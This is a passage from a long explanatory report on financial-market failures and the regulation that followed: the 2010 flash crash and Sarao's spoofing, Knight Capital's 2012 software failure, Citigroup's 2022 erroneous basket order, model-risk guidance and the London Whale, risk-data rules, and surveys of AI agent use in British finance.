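In April 2015, at the request of US prosecutors, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that he intended to cancel. Sarao's program kept large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close, so that other traders would think many people wanted to sell.

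According to the charges, Sarao's trading program ran for more than two hours before the crash on 6 May 2010. Its orders were worth $170 million to $200 million, made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders waiting in the market, and changed more than 19,000 times. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served (about four months) and a year of home detention.

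The guilty plea did not settle what caused the crash. Sarao withdrew the orders about five minutes before prices hit bottom, and he had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), thought it highly unlikely that his orders had caused it. The orders may still have helped to drive buyers away. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades, which could not have revealed these orders because he never meant them to be filled. The joint report did not mention him either, though regulators had studied that afternoon's trading for months.

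Others had already disputed how much the 75,000 contracts mattered. The trade publication FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that Waddell & Reed denied its trades had been disruptive. The exchange's owner, CME Group, said the sales were genuine hedging and denied that the E-mini had caused the crash, according to *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010). Euromoney's *Securities trading* noted that the official account did not convince everyone in the trading business. Waddell & Reed and CME Group both had an interest in the answer, but prices recovered while the program was still selling, which gives their objections some support.

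The data firm Nanex argued that the program could not have pushed prices down directly because it had only placed orders that waited for a buyer. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available at once. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a large S&P 500 fund may have broken, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers of shares.

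In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". That seems right, because the program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, but it did so in a market that had been losing buyers since the morning. The firm's earlier sale was at least as large but slower, and it caused no crash, so the speed of the sale and the state of the market probably mattered more than the amount sold.

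### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Interaction between firms made the flash crash hard to understand, but the failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 began inside a single firm. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure as part of a settlement, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

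Knight's order-routing program, SMARS, received a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once its child orders had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

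In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight meant to delete Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, to activate the new code. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so. On that server, the reused flag still activated Power Peg, which now had no working counter.

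At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. While the router was still trading, Knight's technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, apparently thinking it was the cause. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

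In about 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, sold short another $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight merged with GETCO, another trading firm, within a year.

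A programmer could have understood each step in this chain, but the system was still opaque because nobody had up-to-date knowledge of what was on the servers, and the people who could have compared incoming and outgoing orders had no tool for doing so. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, which makes it hard to call this a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

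### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of index units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

The order system showed a pop-up window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft blocks together. A second window displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows where the orders went, using figures from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator.

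| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Stopped on reaching the trading system | About $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended during the sale | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The selling algorithm helped limit the damage. It spread each order over the rest of the day to avoid moving the price, so only a small part of the total had reached the exchanges when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10, 14 minutes after entering it. Even so, Citigroup had sold 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. While its own orders were pushing prices down, the firm was making internal enquiries and checking newswires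 to find the cause.

Two teams should have caught the error. The first team's staff were on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the parallel decision by Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The second team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

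Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket from 2013, but its London desk did not. London had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, which would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach almost $700 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million, but this alone would still allow the same basket to reach about $87 billion. Only a limit on the total could reliably catch such an error.

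Citigroup had several earlier warnings about its trading controls. In May 2018 one of its desks bought 2 million shares of a company in a closing auction without making the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. A month later its internal auditors gave only "limited assurance" about its electronic trading controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also warned the firm repeatedly. The two regulators fined it about £62 million. This was the Authority's first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the law chambers 11KBW (2024).

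### Pre-trade limits

A pre-trade limit is a check that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset limit on credit or capital
- orders whose price or size is clearly wrong
- orders that appear to be duplicates

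The broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them each year.

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the checks came before orders reached SMARS, so they covered the 212 correct parent orders but not the millions of child orders.

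Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. The firm's main risk monitor relied on a person to watch the screen and remember each limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

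The chief executive's certificate was also defective because it said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, which nobody had noticed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a much stronger reason to check their software.

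At Citigroup, hard limits, which software enforces automatically, stopped more than half of the mistaken basket before it reached the market. Such limits are therefore valuable, but their levels need regular review. The FCA found that Citigroup had raised one key threshold when markets became volatile early in the COVID-19 pandemic and then failed to check whether it still worked. In 2024 ESMA, the EU's markets authority, and national regulators began a joint examination of firms' pre-trade controls.

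### Circuit breakers

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not quite large enough to trigger them. The five-second pause in E-mini trading that day is the best evidence that a halt can help. Buyers returned almost immediately afterwards, though they might have done so anyway. On 20 October 1987, by contrast, shares rose while Chicago's main futures exchange was closed and fell again after it reopened.

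From June 2010 the SEC tested a pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved by 10 percent in five minutes. Berman considered the test successful after about a dozen pauses, but pointed out that it treated the symptom, not the cause. His interviews had also revealed that many firms' own automatic pauses took effect at different times, so some firms withdrew while others kept trading in a market with fewer and fewer buyers. A common rule addressed this problem too.

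In 2013 exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands, known as limit-up/limit-down. Shares in most large companies can't trade at more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the penny trades of 2010.

Trading halts worked less well on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities, most of them ETFs. A halt gives people time to think, but it also removes a price that others may need. Market makers price an ETF from the shares it contains, and many of those shares had not yet opened or were halted themselves. Some ETFs traded far below the value of their holdings.

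On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. Once prices had fallen 5 percent, investors had reason to sell before the 7 percent limit locked them in. The US market-wide limits are much further apart, at 7, 13 and 20 percent, and they halted trading four times in March 2020 without such a rush to the next limit. The design of a circuit breaker therefore appears to matter a great deal.

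### Kill switches and testing

EU rules known as RTS 6 have applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The rules require a firm that uses trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. Firms must also test algorithms before using them, check that each works with the exchange's systems, monitor trading in real time, and assess their own compliance every year.

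A kill switch would have helped Knight only if someone had decided to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They tried to repair the system, although stopping it would have cost far less. At Citigroup, the trader could have cancelled the orders but did not realise for 14 minutes that anything was wrong. Someone must notice the fault and identify the system responsible before using a kill switch, and this will also be true of those proposed for AI agents.

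Kill switches have limits and risks. They cannot undo trades, and Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped. If many firms switch off at once, the market loses its buyers, as happened in May 2010. That risk is a reason to combine kill switches with circuit breakers that apply to all firms, but it is a weak argument against kill switches themselves, because a firm like Knight adds nothing useful to the market while its software is out of control.

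Testing can find faults before they cause losses, but only in the parts a firm thinks to test. Knight never retested Power Peg because it did not expect to use it. Citigroup tested each system separately and did not follow an order through all of them. A test with a deliberately oversized basket could have shown that the order system let through amounts the trading system was not meant to receive.

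The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked how ten firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than those in the FCA's previous review, in 2018. Many blocked bad orders at the server, before they could leave the firm. Some regularly reran their algorithms on data from the most turbulent past markets and updated the data after each new shock.

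Most of the weaknesses were in testing and in people's knowledge of the programs. Some firms simulated too few kinds of market or had no written testing procedures. Some that used outside suppliers' algorithms did not understand well how these had been developed, and such firms relied on the suppliers' own simulations. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, but at some firms they knew too little to challenge the traders. A few self-assessments left out parts of the rules.

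The FCA asked two of the ten firms to attest formally that they would make progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The review relied on documents, a data request and meetings, and the FCA did not report testing the controls itself, so its favourable finding on pre-trade controls deserves some caution. Knight had also judged its own controls adequate, and a 2018 internal audit of Citigroup's equities business had rated the overall effectiveness of its controls at 88 percent.

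### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Three weeks after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a single record of every order and trade in US shares and options. Berman said that with such a record he could have explained the crash a few months earlier. He also expected that building it would force firms to repair their systems and give them more confidence to trade in a crisis. That claim is based on his experience installing risk systems at banks and funds, and is harder to verify than the first.

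In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers did not start reporting to it until June 2020, a decade after the 2010 flash crash that prompted it. Its annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. In December 2025 the company that runs the system proposed changes that would save about $55 million to $73 million a year, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*.

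The record cannot stop a crash, and it does not cover futures, so investigators of another crash like that of 2010 would still have to match its data to those of the futures exchange. But they would no longer have to collect incompatible records from every stock exchange, which was the slowest part of the 2010 investigation. Regulators also use the record to look for fraud and manipulation, but a database that can connect trades to the people behind them raises concerns about privacy and hacking.

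In April 2026 the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) opened a review of the whole system, with abolition among the options. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' association SIFMA blamed the cost overruns on flaws in the system's funding and governance, and wanted the SEC to pay for the system from the agency's own budget. Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would change the funding, rescind the 2012 rule and study whether it had the resources to take over oversight of the system.

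## Rules for checking models and gathering risk data, 2011 to 2026

A bank's risk model does not send orders to an exchange, so pre-trade limits and kill switches cannot catch its mistakes. The mistakes show up later, in the positions that managers choose to hold. After 2008, supervisors tried to make banks question their models before relying on them, and to collect the data that had been missing when Lehman Brothers failed. The rules on models were first seriously tested within a year, at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank.

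### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. The guidance identifies two causes of model risk. A model can contain errors, or a bank can use a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. Some banks had made the second mistake before the crisis, when they applied the price history of AAA corporate bonds to mortgage tranches with the same rating.

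Under the guidance, a bank should keep an inventory of its models. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), extends the list to models in development and models the bank has recently retired. People who neither built nor use a model, and who have no stake in the answer, should then validate it. Validation has three parts, which a model of mortgage defaults can illustrate:

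- *Conceptual soundness.* The validators ask whether the loans used to build the model resemble the loans the bank makes now, and how much the result changes if an assumption, such as the path of house prices, is wrong.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* They check that the data are still correct and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the output with a second model's, and track how often staff overrule it. If overruling the model consistently improves the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.
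- *Outcomes analysis.* They compare predicted defaults with actual ones, using loans from outside the period that supplied the model's numbers. Because defaults take years to appear, they also need early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments.

When a bank revises a model, it should test the old and new versions side by side against actual results. If the new one does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. A bank should also review every model at least once a year.

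All of this depends on effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to have it changed. Reviewers need all three. Several quants who criticised the Gaussian copula before the crisis had the skill, for example, but their banks had reasons to keep using it. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a model's users are a poor substitute for independent reviewers, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

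SR 11-7 applies to one bank at a time. A bank should consider whether its own models share assumptions that could all fail together, but its validators cannot see other banks' models. They could approve a value-at-risk (VaR) model that works well on its own but forces the bank to sell at the same time as its competitors. Daníelsson and colleagues described this danger in 2001, and SR 11-7 does little to address it.

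### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit default swaps on indices of companies, and one of its London traders, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that competitors called him the London Whale. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the portfolio's face value, after subtracting offsetting positions, had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. By the end of that year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

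In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the limit to $140 million instead of cutting the position, while the investment office finished a new VaR model. The bank approved the model at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept adding to the position.

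JPMorgan's own task force examined the model in a report of January 2013. Staff ran the model through a series of Excel spreadsheets, copying figures by hand from one to the next. One step calculated how much a rate, such as the cost of insuring a company's debt, had changed since the previous day. The person who built the model meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates:

Intended: (new rate − old rate) ÷ [(new rate + old rate) ÷ 2]

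The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

Actual: (new rate − old rate) ÷ (new rate + old rate)

If a rate rises from 1.00 to 1.10 percent, the first formula gives a change of 9.5 percent and the second gives 4.8 percent. The second formula halved every change, and therefore also halved the volatility calculated from those changes. VaR is roughly proportional to volatility, so a desk with such a model could double its position without appearing to take more risk.

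According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's report partly blamed the loss on this formula. The task force could not establish when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every contract, and it did not attribute the whole fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million to the mistake. The investment office had also expected the new model to give lower figures even if it worked perfectly, because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk.

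### How the model passed review

SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and JPMorgan had a separate group that reviewed models, as the guidance recommends. The group knew that the model relied on manual spreadsheets but approved it on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process, which the office never did. The Federal Reserve and OCC had singled out spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk", and had written that a bank should restrict or forbid the use of a model with significant deficiencies until it fixed them.

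The task force found that the reviewers had asked for only limited backtesting and had not properly followed up on the resulting questions. A longer test could have exposed an error of this size. JPMorgan's limit used VaR at the 95 percent level, which losses should exceed on 5 percent of days, or about 3 days in 60. If results are normally distributed, losses exceed a VaR half the correct size on about 20 percent of days, or 12 in 60. Detecting that gap takes far less data than distinguishing a model that covers 99 percent of days from one that covers 97 percent, the problem that had troubled the Basel Committee in 1996.

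The investment office had pressed the reviewers to finish because it was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and became more willing to overlook the flaws. Some of the office's own risk staff did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position.

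Other measures had given warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April 2012. Around the start of March, JPMorgan's separate model for calculating capital implied that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it went on to lose. The office's head of market risk wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". He had some reason to doubt them, since they were two to three times higher than before, but the portfolio had also been growing very quickly.

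In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. Ina Drew, who ran the office, described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. Under the normal distribution, a loss that large should happen once in several trillion years. As with Goldman's remark about August 2007, a much more likely explanation is that the estimate of ordinary risk was too low.

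The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued formal orders against JPMorgan Chase on 14 January 2013. The bank told investors that many of the required actions matched what its task force and a board committee had recommended. Later that year it paid about $1 billion in penalties to US and British regulators.

JPMorgan had a review group and an approval process, but its reviewers lacked the standing to tell a profitable office that it had to cut its position or wait. A supervisor who checked only that the group and the process existed would have missed this. SR 11-7 describes the standing reviewers need well, but supervisors can confirm that reviewers have it only by looking for models they have blocked or changed.

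The problem persisted a decade later at Silicon Valley Bank, a lender with about $200 billion of assets. In 2022 its models projected that rising interest rates would hurt it more than its own limits allowed. The bank then changed its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank had not sold anything. It failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, called the new assumption poorly supported.

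### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the comparison of predictions with results, but drops or loosens much of the rest.

The agencies now expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review, and each bank decides how often to check a model based on the model's importance. The earlier text told banks to keep an inventory of their models, but the new text only describes this as common industry practice. It also puts less weight on who validates a model and more on how rigorously they do it.

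The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling as their reasons. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin sent to banks on the same day, adds that a practice suited to one bank may be ineffective at another. There is a good case for this. A large bank can have thousands of models, and experts who spend a week each year on a forecast of branch staffing have less time for the model that values the bank's derivatives. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that small banks did not have to validate their models every year.

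The weak point of this approach is that the bank itself judges which models matter. Before August 2007, UBS would have had little reason to put the measurement of its super-senior tranches near the top of such a list, because that measurement made them look almost riskless. Under the new guidance, a bank should consider the size of the portfolio as well as the model's purpose. That might have drawn attention to the $50 billion, but only if someone had measured the portfolio before subtracting its hedges.

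SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, as long as the bank warns users of the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The 2011 text had a narrower exception, for cases such as a lack of data. JPMorgan's investment office could have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, since it was over its limit every day. That kind of urgency is a reason to be more suspicious of a new model, especially one that would remove the breach.

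The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in many spreadsheets, and programs that follow fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistical methods to estimate possible losses. But the faulty step was only a subtraction and a division, and a bank could easily decide that the guidance does not cover a spreadsheet containing nothing else. The new text also omits the 2011 warning about spreadsheets.

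SR 26-2 states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". This changed less than it appears to, because in 2021 the agencies had already adopted rules under which examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner worried about an unvalidated model therefore has to explain why it endangers the bank, which is hard to do before losses occur. A bank that wants to put off an expensive validation can now quote the sentence in SR 26-2 to support the delay.

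The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other learned models, such as a neural network that estimates the probability of default from a loan application. It does not cover a language model that reads the same application and recommends a refusal, even though the language model is harder to inspect. The OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, "in the near future", but such a request gathers comments and does not set a standard.

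### The British rules

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority took a broader approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and in effect from a year later. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

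| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks that use their own models for capital |
| Model's output | A number | A number | A number or a qualitative result |
| Simple or rule-based calculations | Warning about spreadsheets | Excluded | Similar checks for complex rules that affect important decisions |
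| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's rank |
| Responsibility | Board and senior managers | Clear roles, chosen by the bank | A named senior manager |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exemption |

The difference in the second row affects whether the rules cover AI. A written recommendation from a language model is not a quantitative estimate, so it fitted the US definition badly even before 2026. The British definition can cover it, but SS1/23 was written for models that a bank can document and test in detail. A bank that rents a language model from another company may know very little about how the model was built.

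Britain also differs in making one senior manager at each bank answerable for the whole framework. British regulators can penalise these managers personally, so at least one powerful person at the bank has a reason to listen to the validators. This addresses the weakness at JPMorgan more directly than more documentation would. No large British bank has yet had a modelling failure that would show whether the approach works.

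### Adding up risks inside a bank

Even a validated model produces a wrong result if the bank leaves out some of its positions. The Senior Supervisors Group found in 2009 that many large firms could not combine their exposures across business lines. In January 2013 the Basel Committee responded with fourteen principles on risk data, known by their document number, BCBS 239. Eleven are for banks and three are for their supervisors.

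A bank that meets the principles can produce accurate and complete figures for all its important risks, and do so quickly in a crisis. It must also be able to answer questions nobody anticipated. A regular report might show total lending to each country, but if a shipping canal closes, the board may need to know by the next morning how much the bank has lent to companies that depend on the canal. The bank can work this out only if its divisions label customers and contracts in the same way, and if staff don't have to reconcile the records by hand.

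The Committee expected the world's most important banks to comply with the principles by January 2016. In March 2017 it reported that only one of the 30 banks assessed fully complied. In November 2023 it reported that two of 31 did, and that no principle had been fully put into practice by every bank.

A bank can fall short of full compliance because one division still corrects its figures manually, so the count does not mean that the other 29 banks knew as little about their risks as UBS did in 2007. Most had made progress, but almost eight years after the deadline the Committee still reported that hardly any had finished the work. Replacing old systems is expensive and brings in no noticeable trading revenue.

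Supervisors have also been slow to penalise delay, though Citigroup is an exception. The OCC fined it $400 million in October 2020 for long-standing weaknesses in risk management and data, and in July 2024 the OCC and the Federal Reserve added $136 million because it had not made enough progress. A bank of Citigroup's size had not fixed its data problems in nearly four years, even though regulators were watching closely and its management described the work as a priority.

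### A name for every company

Lehman's trading partners had struggled to establish which of its many companies had signed their contracts. One remedy was the legal entity identifier, a standard 20-character code that permanently identifies a single company. A bank whose systems list "Lehman Bros Intl", "LBIE" and "Lehman Brothers Europe" can use the code to see that all three are the same borrower.

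G20 leaders endorsed the system in 2012. The CFTC planned for firms to have a code by the time they had to start reporting swaps, and used a temporary version until the international one was ready. Companies have since registered well over two million codes. Since 2017 the public record has also included many companies' parents, so a bank can add up what a whole group owes it.

This is probably the most successful of the data reforms, and the most modest. Regulators only had to agree on a name for each company, which reveals no trade secrets and costs the company little. Coverage is good among firms that trade derivatives but much thinner among ordinary businesses. Many companies also fail to renew their codes each year, which leaves their recorded addresses and owners out of date. The code also identifies who owes money without showing how much they owe.

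### Looking for the Whale in the swap data

The amounts were supposed to come from swap data repositories, central databases that receive a report of every swap. Congress required these databases in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 so that regulators could spot a position as dangerous as AIG's. Dealers began reporting to the repositories on 31 December 2012.

Less than three months later, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia (2013), in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, told compliance staff and lawyers that the agency's staff could not find the London Whale in the data. The CFTC had specified which facts to report but not the format, so more than 70 dealers each used their own. Every swap came with over a thousand fields, many empty. None of the agency's programs could load the files without crashing, although there were only thousands of swaps a day.

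O'Malia qualified his remark about the Whale a month later, in *Making the CFTC's Surveillance Work* (2013). He explained that JPMorgan had built the position before reporting began, when the CFTC could see only the part that had gone through a clearing house. The search was therefore not a fair test of whether the repositories would have revealed the position as it grew, but it did show that the agency could not yet have recognised another one like it.

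A year later, O'Malia (2014) reported in *Disruptive Data* that the CFTC still could not measure exposures from the repositories. To look at swaps, an employee had to log in to each of four repositories separately, request a report and scroll through more than 200 columns. The agency needed two economists working full time to produce its weekly summary of the market. O'Malia had criticized how the CFTC wrote its rules and soon left to run the derivatives industry's trade association, so he had reasons to stress the agency's mistakes. But he described its daily work in detail, and its later actions support his account.

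In 2013 CFTC staff began to standardise the fields, starting with 30 for credit default swaps. The agency rewrote the reporting rules in 2020, and since December 2022 dealers have had to use a single technical format. Standard codes for most types of swap followed in January 2024. Getting records that a computer could readily combine took more than twelve years from the act of Congress, about as long as the stock exchanges and brokers needed for their audit trail.

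### What regulators could see now

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 was a partial test of the rules. Archegos, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, had used swaps with several banks to bet heavily on a few companies' shares. When the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Each bank knew what Archegos owed it but not how much Archegos had borrowed elsewhere. LTCM's lenders had lacked the same information in 1998.

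The repositories could not reveal Archegos's positions because Congress had divided oversight of swaps between two agencies. The CFTC oversees swaps on broad indices, such as the Whale's, and the SEC oversees swaps on a single company or security, such as Archegos's. Reporting to the SEC's repositories began only in November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed. The SEC can now add up a client's positions across dealers, but banks still can't see the client's positions at other banks, so a warning depends on the SEC checking the data in time.

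AIG's swaps on mortgage CDOs would also fall under the SEC today. With current records, officials could quickly draw up a list of the buyers, which they lacked in September 2008, and each buyer would have its own identifier. They would still struggle to predict collateral calls, because the prices of the tranches were in dispute.

The repositories would not have shown most of UBS's $50 billion of super-senior tranches, because UBS owned them outright and a repository records swaps, not the bonds a bank holds. Its managers would still have to find such a position in the bank's own systems. The Basel Committee's principles apply to those systems, but only two of the 31 banks fully met them.

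## Learned models and AI agents in finance, 2017 to 2026

Large banks were still combining their old records when they began to rely on models that learned from data rather than following hand-written rules. In November 2017 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, warned that widespread use of methods nobody could interpret or audit might become a risk to the whole financial system. It also expected firms to become dependent on a few outside suppliers. By late 2026 most of the British firms that regulators surveyed used AI, much of it bought from other companies, but very few let it trade or make payments by itself.

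### What firms have deployed

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed the use of AI in British finance since 2019. The share of responding firms that used it rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2026, although different firms answered each time. The 2024 survey, published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024), lists gradient boosting as the most common method, with 32 percent of reported uses. This method builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Any single tree is readable, but a person can't follow the sum of several hundred. By 2026, generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56 percent of reported systems.

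The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents. The percentages in the table come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm can appear in more than one row.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms, roughly |
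|---|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, but ask a person to approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little supervision at the time | 2% | 2 |

Most of these agents write code or help with office work. No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

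Other surveys suggest that autonomy is more widespread. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58 percent of all the firms, compared with 2 percent with broad autonomy in Britain. The gap probably comes mostly from how "autonomy" is defined. An agent that resets a password under fixed rules also acts without a person, and if such agents count as autonomous, the British figure is at least 46 percent.

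Trading firms have used learned models for years, but mostly without letting them trade directly. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a common compromise in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), in which a firm uses a neural network to search for trading signals and then feeds them into a conventional program whose behaviour is easier to predict. Hall also cited a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, in which firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely but relied mainly on simple statistical formulas.

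### Knowledge of bought-in systems

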